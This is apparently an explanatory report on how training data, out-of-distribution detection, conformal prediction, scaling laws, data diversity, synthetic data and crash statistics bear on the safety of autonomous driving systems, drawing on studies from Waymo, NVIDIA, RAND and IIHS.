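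Ross and colleagues tested this in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track from which the kart could fall. Training on more laps by a human expert did not reduce the number of falls. The laps were all much alike and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. The researchers' remedy was a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a model on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the model drive and record the situations it gets into.
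3. Ask the expert for the correct action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, train a new model and repeat.

Each round added about one lap of data. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the ordinary imitator often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger collected examples of being stuck, so its model learned to get free.

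In theory, DAgger makes the number of mistakes grow roughly in proportion to T instead of T², if the expert could recover quickly from the model's mistakes. Letting an unfinished model drive a real car is dangerous, so engineers need a simulator or a person ready to intervene. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) uses a variant called HG-DAgger, in which a human takes control when the robot gets into trouble and the corrections become training data. Takeovers by test drivers could also provide training data if the log records who was in control.

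Researchers disagree about how much such corrections help in general. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that being able to question the expert does not help in the worst case. That result covers tasks where a single mistake cannot be corrected, whereas a kart drifting towards the edge can steer back. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) argues that the benefits seen in experiments may have other causes, because those experiments typically did not isolate the effect of the loss function, the measure of error that training minimizes.

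The worst case is more severe for continuous actions such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the physical system is stable. It also finds that expert data that cover the possible situations well avoid this problem, which suggests recording some deliberate recoveries as well as normal driving.

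### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If engineers can't prevent a shift, software may at least be able to notice it. An OOD detector gives each input a score for unfamiliarity and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. Most detectors belong to one of these families:

| Family | What it measures | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Feature distance | How far the network's internal description of an image is from those of training images | The network never learned the features that make the new object different |
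| Output confidence | Whether the network strongly prefers one label | The network is confidently wrong, or a familiar image is ambiguous |
| Ensembles | Whether several separately trained networks disagree | All the networks make the same mistake |
| Reconstruction and density | How poorly a model of familiar images reproduces the new one, or how improbable it rates it | Some unfamiliar images are easy to reproduce or receive a high probability |

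Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that none of these measurements shows whether an input comes from a different distribution. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether feature distance could pick out images of dogs. The network's training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats. Feature distance achieved an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar image a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In tests of 14 larger image models, confidence-based detectors that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

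More training data can make a model better or worse at detecting unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues found that larger models trained on more varied images were generally better detectors because they learned more features. But adding familiar images can weaken ensembles and similar methods, which measure uncertainty about a model's parameters, because that uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows. In one experiment, a classifier using this approach became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as the number of familiar images in its training set increased. Training on examples of unfamiliar images helps a model detect similar ones, but in another experiment it lowered the network's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed.

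Unfamiliarity is also only a rough guide to error. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), who study software that helps aircraft find the runway, therefore separate three tasks in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether conditions such as weather and position are within the permitted range. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor compares the input with the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor tries to predict whether the model will make a mistake on a given input, familiar or not.

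Mistakes are especially hard to predict when a system misses something. *TRIM* (2026) notes that if a lidar detector overlooks an object, it may produce no detection, leaving a monitor with no confidence score to check. Irrelevant details can also cause false alarms. Hodge and colleagues describe a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings. It should work normally under black ones, but many detectors would treat the new colour as a warning.

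Their review found many techniques, but researchers had tested most of them on small or medium-sized datasets and verified few in safety-critical settings. Very few papers reported how long a detector takes to run, and even fewer gave its worst-case time. Delays matter because a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres in 100 milliseconds, and a fast average does not rule out an occasional long delay. The review also criticises authors who equate "in distribution" with "safe" or rely on accuracy alone. A detector that checks ten frames a second with 99% accuracy still makes an error every ten seconds on average.

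### When no detector can learn the difference

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked whether better algorithms could solve these problems in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They call out-of-distribution (OOD) detection learnable if some algorithm approaches the lowest achievable error as its training set grows, for all familiar and unfamiliar distributions within a given range. They proved that OOD detection is not learnable when that range is unrestricted.

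One reason unfamiliar conditions are hard to detect is that they can look like familiar ones. Suppose a car's training images include morning mist but no smoke from fires. At a distance the two can look identical, and when they do, a detector must give the same answer for both. The better answer depends on how often each occurs, and adding more images of mist would not help because they contain no information about smoke.

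Detection can also be impossible even when familiar and new kinds of input do not overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved this even for a weaker definition of learning, which sets no advance limit on the number of examples required. Any finite training set leaves gaps, and an input that falls in one could come from the same distribution as the training data or from a new one.

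They also found more encouraging cases. If every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance from every familiar one, a system can accept only inputs within that distance of a training example. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. However, engineers cannot confirm from familiar data alone that the gap exists. Fang and colleagues likewise found that detection is learnable for images with clearly different content and style, but concluded that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. A boat on the motorway is much easier to detect as unfamiliar than smoke that resembles mist.

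### Prediction regions that assume nothing has changed

Another approach, conformal prediction, attaches a reliable margin of error to each prediction from any model, however poor. Suppose a model predicts where a pedestrian will be in three seconds. Engineers measure the distance between the predicted and actual positions in 99 cases that they did not use for training. If the 90th smallest distance is 1.2 metres, they draw a circle of that radius around each new prediction. The circle will contain the pedestrian at least 90% of the time.

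The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest (ignoring ties). This reasoning fails if fog makes the new error likely to be large.

Even without a shift, 90% is an average over all conditions. The circles could contain the pedestrian 90.5% of the time in clear air and only 40.5% in fog, which averages to 90% if fog makes up 1% of cases. In the winter month with 20% fog, the average would fall to 80.5%.

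*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced a correction that weights each old case by how much more or less common its conditions have become. In this example, each foggy case gets a weight of 20/1, or 20, and each clear case gets 80/99, or about 0.81. This restores the 90% average for the winter month, though coverage in fog alone may still be lower. The correction has the same limits as reweighting a fleet's uploads. The guarantee in the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) assumes known weights, and the one in *JAWS* (2022) assumes that the old data cover every kind of input in the new setting. The relationship between inputs and correct answers must also be unchanged, so the method cannot repair concept shift. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, which makes the actual coverage more variable (*Conformal Predictive Systems Under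 Covariate Shift*, 2024). By Kish's formula, 10,000 old cases with these weights are worth about 2,150 equally weighted ones.

The standard correction also assumes that the new conditions do not depend on the training data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) describes a version for systems whose training affects what they encounter next.

### What happened on real driving data

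Prediction regions calibrated under one set of conditions can fail under another, and correcting for the shift can make them too large to be useful. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) used the public nuScenes driving dataset to calibrate 90% regions on road users who were driving straight, then tested them on road users who were turning. The regions contained the right answer only 67% of the time. One method that allows for a shift raised this to 92%, but increased the average radius from 20 to 31 metres, which more than doubles the area. A vehicle that had to avoid a circle 62 metres across would seldom be able to move.

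A shift can also make the regions too cautious. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) calibrated on nuScenes trajectories slower than 5 metres per second and tested on faster ones. Coverage was 99.8%, above the 90% target. The paper presents this as evidence of robustness, but slow and fast trajectories are not exchangeable, so the coverage guarantee did not apply. Coverage exceeded the target for this model and this shift, but with another model it could have fallen below.

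Reweighting can fail even with apparently correct weights. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) tested corrections for label shift on nuImages, a set of driving images, with a 90% coverage target. Coverage stayed below 90% even with the "true" weights, probably because more than the frequency of each label had changed. Methods that allowed for uncertainty in the weights exceeded the target, partly because their wide margins also happened to compensate for the mismatch. Those margins shrink as the sample grows, so more data would gradually remove this accidental protection.

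Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, examined whether an error limit met in one condition still holds in another. They trained groups of four neural networks to find cars in lidar data from the public datasets nuScenes and KITTI. The software rejected any detection whose uncertainty was above a threshold. They chose the threshold so that the share of accepted detections that were wrong in each frame, averaged across frames, stayed below a limit. They then applied the same threshold in a different condition.

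In one case, a threshold chosen in clear weather was meant to keep wrong detections to at most 10% of those accepted. The actual share was 9% in clear weather but 17% in rain. Before filtering, the share of wrong detections had risen from 33% to 42%. The AUROC of the uncertainty score did not reflect this and rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856, because it measures how well the score separates correct from wrong detections, regardless of how common the wrong ones are. With a stricter 1% limit, some thresholds still met the limit in the new condition, but they kept at most 29% of the correct detections, so a system using them would need another way to avoid the cars it rejected.

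These figures are based on treating each frame as independent, although nuScenes frames half a second apart show much the same scene. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, only 5 of their 240 tests were conclusive, compared with 168 when they counted frames. None of the five showed a failure, so the evidence that rain breaks the threshold is only suggestive. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 frames but just 150 scenes, 24 of them in daytime rain. Patel and Jung calculate that a team would need at least 299 independent clear recordings to choose the threshold and 368 rainy ones to test it in order to establish that a 1% limit carries over from clear weather to rain, even if the detector accepted no wrong detections in any of them.

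## When does more data make an autonomous system better?

Driving models usually improve as their training sets grow, often by a predictable amount. In many kinds of machine learning, error follows a power law, which means that each doubling of the training data multiplies the error by the same factor. If that factor is 0.93, ten doublings, or about 1,000 times as much data, roughly halve the error. Each further improvement therefore requires more additional data than the last. A company can estimate the benefit of a larger dataset before paying for it by training on smaller datasets and extending the curve.

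Large fleets also encounter events that small ones almost never do, and reweighting or careful labelling cannot recover an event that nobody has recorded. If a hazard occurs once in 10 million miles, a test fleet of 100 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would encounter it about once in three years. Tesla's customers were driving roughly 29 million miles a day with FSD by late April 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026), so they would encounter it about three times a day. Tesla also reports that its manually driven cars cover over 30 billion miles a year in the United States, enough for about 300 encounters a year with a hazard that occurs once in 100 million miles.

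### Waymo's scaling laws

The best public evidence for scale in driving comes from Waymo. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, drew on 447,000 hours of driving that covered 5.6 million miles. They trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. Each model received five seconds of history and predicted the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users. The researchers described the models' prediction error, or loss, with a formula of this form:

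**loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

In the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, L is the model's loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training examples, and the other letters are constants. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because some outcomes, such as whether the car ahead will turn left, can't be predicted with certainty. If D grows while N stays fixed, the last term shrinks towards zero, but the loss never falls below E + A/N^α. More data therefore helps little once the model's size becomes the main limit.

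Baniodeh and colleagues found that, as computing power increases, the best model size grows about 1.5 times as fast as the best dataset size. With ten times the computing power, the best model is about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same computing power, the best driving model was about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model, which leaves more computing power for training on additional data. The researchers suggest that driving models may need so many examples because some kinds of driving are rare in the data.

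They then tested whether models with lower loss drove better. They adapted the models to follow a route and ran them in 30-second simulated scenarios, where some of the other road users could react. A scenario counted as a failure if the model caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell roughly as a power law as computing power grew, so lower open-loop error went together with better closed-loop driving.

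This is strong evidence for scaling, but only weak evidence for collecting data indiscriminately. Baniodeh and colleagues increased model size and data together, so the effect of data cannot be separated from that of model size. They used only data from trained safety drivers, then filtered it and removed duplicates. The models also received lists of objects, road lines and traffic lights instead of raw sensor readings, so a car hidden by fog could be missing from both the input and the answer treated as correct. The loss curve was starting to flatten, possibly because the models were close to the limit of what anyone can predict, but Baniodeh and colleagues also list other possible causes, including dataset size, overlap between examples and details lost before the data reached the model.

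### Tesla's 10-billion-mile target

In January 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that safe unsupervised self-driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data, according to Carscoops. His reason, quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla’s Elon Musk*, was that reality has a "super long tail of complexity". By May, Tesla's customers had driven more than 10.03 billion miles with FSD (Supervised), including 3.7 billion in cities. By November, the total for Tesla's driver assistance had passed 27.5 billion kilometres (about 17 billion miles), according to Sina Auto's *特斯拉：截至2026年11月，特斯拉辅助驾驶已陪伴全球车主行驶超275亿公里* (2026).

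Tesla customers' cars still need a driver. On its October earnings call, Tesla promised that they would drive unsupervised the following year (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). Tesla does run some robotaxis without supervision, and in early September it announced that they had driven a total of 1 million miles (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). On 2 December it announced 10 million autonomous robotaxi miles, though this figure may include supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

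In addition, Musk's target was for training data, while Tesla's counter covers all driving with the system switched on, and the cars probably never upload data from most of it.

Scaling laws give no reason to expect a threshold at any particular mileage. On a power-law curve, the error falls smoothly, and when it becomes low enough depends on the model, the sensors and the driving conditions. Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver long before its driverless fleet reached even 1 billion miles, but it used lidar, radar and detailed maps, and operated only in certain areas. A camera-only car meant to work almost anywhere may well need more data. Tesla passed 10 billion miles without reaching the goal, which shows that the number was a poor forecast but does not prove that data cannot get Tesla there.

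### NVIDIA's test of 8,192 hours

Naumann, Gu and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA came closer to testing the effect of data alone. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), they trained a simple model to predict a car's path over the next three seconds from a front camera image, the car's current motion and a navigation command. They used ten training sets, doubling in size from 16 to 8,192 hours. Each set contained the previous one and kept a similar mix of roads, light and weather. The test drives came from areas not used in training.

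Open-loop error fell all the way to 8,192 hours, but increasingly slowly. The last doubling reduced the average error at the end of the predicted path from 0.936 to 0.912 metres, or by 2.6%. From the fitted curve, the researchers projected how much more driving the same model would need:

| Further reduction in error | Additional driving |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 4,000 hours |
| 3% | About 29,000 hours |
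| 5% | About 273,000 hours |

The last figure equals 31 years of continuous recording. The fitted curve levels off only about 7% below the error at 8,192 hours, so on this projection no amount of data would reduce the error by 10%. Even these estimates may be too optimistic. A curve fitted to the sets of up to 2,048 hours predicted that the model would reach 0.912 metres with 4,793 hours, but the model needed 8,192.

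A larger model helped much more. Replacing the part that processes images with one about twice as large let the system reach the same error with around 3,000 hours of data, which is 63% less. This fits Waymo's formula, in which a small model limits the benefit of extra examples. A team that saw only the first curve might have spent years collecting data when it needed a larger model.

Adding cameras on the left and right made little difference to the overall error in tests with up to 1,024 hours of data. But with 512 hours, three cameras reduced the error on turns and lane changes by 4 to 5%. Those manoeuvres made up only 8% of the data, so the improvement had little effect on the average. A company that judged the extra cameras by overall error might remove them, even though they help with turns and lane changes.

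The closed-loop results were much worse. Naumann and colleagues put the models in a simulator and measured how far they drove before leaving the road area. The distance increased with training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at around 1 kilometre, even though open-loop error kept falling. Neither altering the training images to resemble the simulator's nor enlarging the part of the model that plans the path removed the plateau.

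The simulator test used only two highway scenarios with little traffic, in which the main task was to stay in lane. More data might have helped with junctions or pedestrians, which the test hardly covered. The simulated images also differed from real ones, which may partly explain the plateau. The researchers attribute the plateau partly to distribution shift, in which an imitating model's own mistakes lead it into situations that differ from its training data.

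Waymo's and NVIDIA's results seem to conflict: open-loop gains carried over to closed-loop driving in Waymo's study but not in NVIDIA's. Baniodeh and colleagues point out that earlier studies that found a mismatch compared models with different designs. That does not explain NVIDIA's result, because the plateau appeared as the same design received more data. A better explanation may be that Waymo's models used lists of objects as input, which avoids the difference between real and simulated images. They also learned to predict other road users as well as the car, and Waymo increased model size and data together. Nobody has yet tested these explanations by changing one factor at a time.

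### New places or more hours?

The NVIDIA study cannot show whether the benefit came from the extra hours of data or from the new roads that came with them. Suomela, Takahata and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments*, using small delivery-style robots that travel on pavements. Members of the public steered the robots over the internet as a game. After cleaning, the dataset contained 4,565 hours from 161 locations in 35 countries.

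The researchers trained 21 models on different subsets of this data, varying the number of locations and the hours of data from each. Each model received a camera image and the distance and direction to its goal, but no map. They tested every model on real robots at sites in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana, and excluded all data from within 95 kilometres of those sites from training. Across all the study's experiments, the robots drove themselves for 125 kilometres.

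Among models that each had 128 hours of data in total, doubling the number of locations reduced failures by about 15%, although it also halved the hours per location. Adding hours at the same locations had almost no effect, and two hours per location seemed to be enough. Players had mostly repeated roughly the same routes, so the extra hours added little independent data.

Variety also has diminishing returns, although the benefit had not levelled off at 64 locations. If each doubling of locations cuts failures by 15%, halving failures would take about 20 times as many locations. A team with 64 would need roughly 1,300.

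Local data still had some value. A model trained on 3,600 hours from 153 other locations travelled an average of 64 metres along a test route before its first failure. Adding 25 hours from each test site raised this to 123 metres. A model trained only on 25 hours from its test site travelled 39 metres and tended to repeat the route it had learned, even when its goal was elsewhere.

Suomela and colleagues acknowledge that four test sites are few and recommend repeating the work with about ten times as many. Each model made 90 attempts at short stretches of route, so a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of at least 10 percentage points. The overall trend is therefore more reliable than the difference between any two models. Models trained on one set of eight locations got stuck spinning in circles at the Kenyan site, which shows that some locations supply worse data than others. Each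 robot stays near its home base, so a new location usually brings a new robot with its own camera and sensor faults, and some of the benefit may have come from differences in hardware rather than streets.

These results suggest that a large fleet can also help by collecting data in more varied conditions. Tesla has cars in every US state, so its fleet records new places and weather as well as more miles. A robotaxi service in a few cities adds hours of driving much faster than it adds new streets, and its next million miles downtown may improve its software less than its first 10,000 miles in a new city.

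Before sending out more vehicles, a company can use its existing data to test whether adding locations helps more than adding hours at each one. It would train one model on all the hours from half of its locations and another on half the hours from every location, then test both somewhere new. If the model trained on fewer locations does worse, the next recording trip should go to new places.

### Which kinds of variety help

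Robot arms offer a cheaper way to study variety than cars. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), Shi, Chen and colleagues trained a model on different samples from a collection of over a million recordings of one type of robot. They then gave every version the same further training on four tasks, such as pouring water and folding shorts, and scored how much of each task it completed:

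| Initial training data | Average score, out of 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.28 |
| A tenth of the data, from few scenes | 0.33 |
| A tenth, from the tasks most like the test | 0.36 |
| A tenth, sampled from every task | 0.46 |
| All of it | 0.58 |

The three smaller sets were the same size. The most varied set beat the one chosen for its relevance to the test, even though fewer of its recordings showed the skills the test required (59% versus 71%). A varied tenth of the data provided 60% of the benefit of the whole collection. The other nine-tenths still helped, so quantity also matters once the data are varied enough.

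Variety of scenes mattered more than variety of skills when the researchers added visual distractions or changed the objects and surroundings. Variety of robots mattered less. A model trained on only one type of robot adapted to three others about as well as a model trained on many types, and sometimes better. But the two models learned from different datasets, so the single-robot data may have been of higher quality.

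Variety among the people demonstrating the tasks could even hurt performance. When two people make the same movement at different speeds, the training data pairs the same image with conflicting actions. Adjusting the recordings to more consistent speeds raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, a gain that Shi and colleagues equate to using 2.5 times as much data for the initial training.

*EgoVerse* (Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues, 2026) used 1,362 hours of first-person video of people doing manual tasks, and found that a wider range of demonstrators improved predictions for people outside the training set. This appears to conflict with the results of Shi and colleagues, but they measured how well a robot did its job, while *EgoVerse* measured predictions of human movement from recordings. A prediction model has to cope with all the ways people move, such as every pedestrian's walking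 style, whereas a robot needs only one good way to do a task such as pouring water.

Both groups found that new scenes help. Once a scene had a moderate amount of data, Punamiya and colleagues gained more from adding scenes than from recording longer in the same ones. They measured this offline and caution that it still needs tests on robots. In separate robot tests, eight hours of varied human recordings helped little until the researchers added about two hours of human recordings that matched the robot's own tasks and surroundings. The small matched set apparently let the model relate human movements to the robot's.

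In driving, much of the data shows cars going straight, so variety may matter even more. Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that adding rare driving scenarios to a training set worked better than adding randomly chosen ones.

### Duplicate views from several sensors

Vehicles also record the same object several times at once, because their cameras' views overlap. *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these duplicates help an object detector. When two cameras captured the same object, the researchers compared how much of it each image showed. If the difference was large enough, they deleted the label on the less complete view.

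mAP50 is a detection score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed objects and false alarms. On a ten-scene subset of the nuScenes driving dataset, deleting duplicates raised mAP50 for three of the six overlapping camera pairs, for example from 0.66 to 0.70. With so few scenes, gains of that size could be due to chance.

The larger Argoverse 2 dataset gave the opposite result. The researchers deleted between 4.1% and 8.6% of the labels, and every model scored below the original 0.640, with scores falling steadily to 0.604 as they removed more labels. Zhou and colleagues describe these scores as near the baseline, but the decline suggests that the "redundant" labels contained useful information. A detector learns to recognise partly visible cars from examples cut off by the edge of a picture. If such a car stays in the picture without a label, the detector may also learn to treat it as background.

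Zhou and colleagues also found that lidar and cameras overlap most for objects close to the vehicle, and that discarding nearby lidar detections had little effect on overall detection. Discarding them may be a reasonable way to shrink a training set, but a vehicle on the road should still use nearby lidar points, because they can reveal objects that a camera blinded by glare would miss.

### What models learn about other cars

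Better average driving does not show that a model has learned to anticipate danger. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines this with linear probes, simple classifiers used to test whether a particular fact can be read from a network's internal values. If a probe can predict where another car will be in two seconds, the network contains that information in an accessible form.

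In simulation, imitation models trained on up to 80,000 recorded scenes improved until about 20,000 scenes and then levelled off. Probes showed that the models increasingly disregarded distant cars as the training data grew, but still attended to nearby cars both when they were moving closer and when they were moving away.

In simulated collisions, the car about to be hit became prominent in the network's internal values only in the last second. A vehicle moving at 15 metres per second travels 15 metres in that time, which is too short a distance to stop even with hard braking. But the analysis covers only drives that ended in a collision, so it would miss any drives in which the network noticed a dangerous car early and avoided it. The result therefore describes only failures and doesn't show how the network handles danger in general.

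The researchers also removed the other vehicles from the scenes. The models then left the road more often, even though driving should have been easier. They had apparently learned to use traffic as a guide to where the road goes, a shortcut that works in most recordings because they contain other cars. Larger training sets reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Jeon and colleagues then edited the networks' internal values to change their predictions about another car. The edits changed the planned path, as read by a second probe, in about 60% of 181 cases across three kinds of model. Correcting a wrong prediction sometimes moved the plan back to a safer path. This suggests that the models can use better predictions when they have them, so training that rewards early recognition of dangerous cars might help more than additional ordinary scenes. However, the probes divided the surroundings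 into squares 12.5 metres wide, which is too coarse to distinguish a near miss from a collision.

### Synthetic data for rare events

Simulation can supply events that are too rare or dangerous to record. An engineer can place a simulated child behind a parked van, then vary the child's speed, the light and the width of the street to create thousands of versions. The simulator also records every object's position, so the labels are exact even for people who are barely visible in the camera image.

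Simulated practice can also be more useful than recordings because the model's mistakes affect what happens next. Jeon and colleagues compared their imitation models with models that learned by trial and error in a simulator (reinforcement learning). The reinforcement-learning models started from at most 10,000 recorded scenes but had far fewer collisions. However, Jeon and colleagues tested both kinds in the simulator where the reinforcement-learning models had practised, so some of the advantage might disappear on a real road.

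The number of synthetic examples can be as misleading as the number of video frames. If an artist designs 20 kinds of road debris and a program renders each in 5,000 positions, the dataset has 100,000 images but only 20 kinds of debris. The model may also learn the simulator's peculiarities. If simulated smoke always has slightly softer edges than real smoke, a detector can score perfectly on simulated fires but miss a real one. Testing it with the same simulator would hide the problem, because the training and test data share the error.

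Engineers can test realism in several ways, and each can miss something:

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare statistics such as speeds and following distances | Whether simulated traffic behaves normally overall | Unrealistic behaviour in rare events, which barely affect the averages |
| Train a classifier to tell real images from synthetic ones | Whether visible differences remain | Whether those differences affect driving |
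| Recreate a real drive and run the same software on both versions | Whether the software reacts in the same way | Events that nobody has recorded |
| Train with and without synthetic data, then test on real cases | Whether the synthetic data improve performance | Small effects, if there are few real cases |

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition whose metrics Jeon and colleagues used, takes the statistical approach. It checks whether a simulator's range of possible futures gives a reasonable probability to what road users actually did. This is a good test for ordinary traffic but a weaker one for a driver going the wrong way on a motorway, because the recordings used for comparison contain few or no such drivers.

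Recreating real drives in simulation would have helped to explain NVIDIA's plateau. If the model had made similar predictions from real and simulated images of the same road, unrealistic images would have been an unlikely cause. Large differences would have suggested that the simulator was the cause.

Testing on real cases gives the most direct evidence, but it requires some of the rare events that the synthetic data were meant to replace. Suppose a company has 150 independent recordings of debris on the road, uses 50 to design the simulation, and keeps 100 for the final test. If the detector finds the debris in 90 of those 100, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a large improvement, but not to show that the detector misses only one case in 1,000.

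No amount of synthetic data can show how often an event such as wrong-way driving happens on real roads, because an engineer chose its frequency in the simulation. But synthetic data can show how the software responds to a wrong-way driver, which engineers might otherwise learn only from a crash.

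## How much does a record of safe operation prove?

Operational data are records of a system in use, including its successes, failures and interventions. The simplest safety argument from such data is that a fleet has driven many miles with few crashes. The strength of this argument depends on how rare crashes are and on whether all the miles came from the same system in the same conditions.

### 275 million miles without a death

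*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. At the time, about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. The report considered the simplest case, in which nobody dies during the test.

1. Suppose every mile carries the same small risk of a death, r, whatever happened on earlier miles. The chance of no deaths in m miles is (1 − r) multiplied by itself m times, which is very close to e^(−rm).
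2. For 95% confidence, a vehicle that is only as safe as human drivers must have no more than a 5% chance of producing such a clean record, so e^(−rm) = 0.05.
3. Taking logarithms gives rm = 3.00, and therefore:

**m = 3.00 / r**

If r is 1.09 per 100 million miles, the required distance is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover it.

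The 95% means that a vehicle no safer than human drivers would fail the test at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that the vehicle is safer than a human driver. Safer vehicles can fail too, since one that is twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one that is ten times as safe has a 74% chance. If one death occurs, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

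The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- The miles are independent. Suppose a vehicle is perfectly safe in nine winters out of ten, but in the tenth an unusual kind of ice makes it ten times as deadly as the average human driver. Its long-run death rate equals the human rate, yet it has a 90% chance of completing 275 million miles in one year without a death, instead of 5%.
- The software stays the same. Otherwise the miles belong to several different systems.
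- The conditions stay the same. Miles in Phoenix say little about snow.
- Reporting is complete. If half of all failures never reach the record, a clean record needs twice the distance.

Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), points out that the RAND calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. He defends its conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is distance driven without an accident. Developers also have simulations, track tests and engineering analysis, but they have to justify how much weight that evidence deserves.

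### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

The best evidence that volume can work comes from Waymo. Its latest peer-reviewed comparison of overall crash rates, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to the end of June 2026:

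| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals come from a standard calculation for rare events, which treats crashes as independent and the human crash rate as known. The differences are so large that moderate clustering of crashes would not matter much. If clustering doubled the margin of error for injury crashes, the reduction would still be roughly 77% to 87%.

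The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes and state mileage data from the areas where Waymo operates. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. All crashes count, regardless of who was at fault.

The benchmark covers a very large amount of human driving, but Waymo calculates that miles beyond about the first 100 million hardly narrow the interval. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the small number of Waymo crashes.

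Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), who are outside the company, reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They used crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, when companies had to report even contacts that a human driver would ignore. The researchers therefore read the narratives of 736 crashes involving various companies' vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one, leaving aside damage to expensive sensors. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes.

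Driverless Waymo vehicles were involved in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. For comparison, Collision Repair Mag reports 900,509 crashes involving human drivers over about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower. The judgements about which crashes to include were subjective, but the researchers would have had to wrongly exclude about 140 Waymo crashes, more than twice the number they included, to erase the difference.

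According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo crashed 76% less often than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% less often in Los Angeles and only 35% less often in San Francisco, but 4% more often in Austin. The Austin figure is weak evidence because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would have had about two crashes over that distance at the overall rate, so one crash more or less would change the result by about 50 percentage points. The San Francisco figure deserves more attention, and Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that it may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police.

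### Objections to the comparison

Streetsblog USA considers the average human driver too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect on the roads as they are now, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. This is fair, but it doesn't address whether the standard is too low. Even if sober, attentive drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs.

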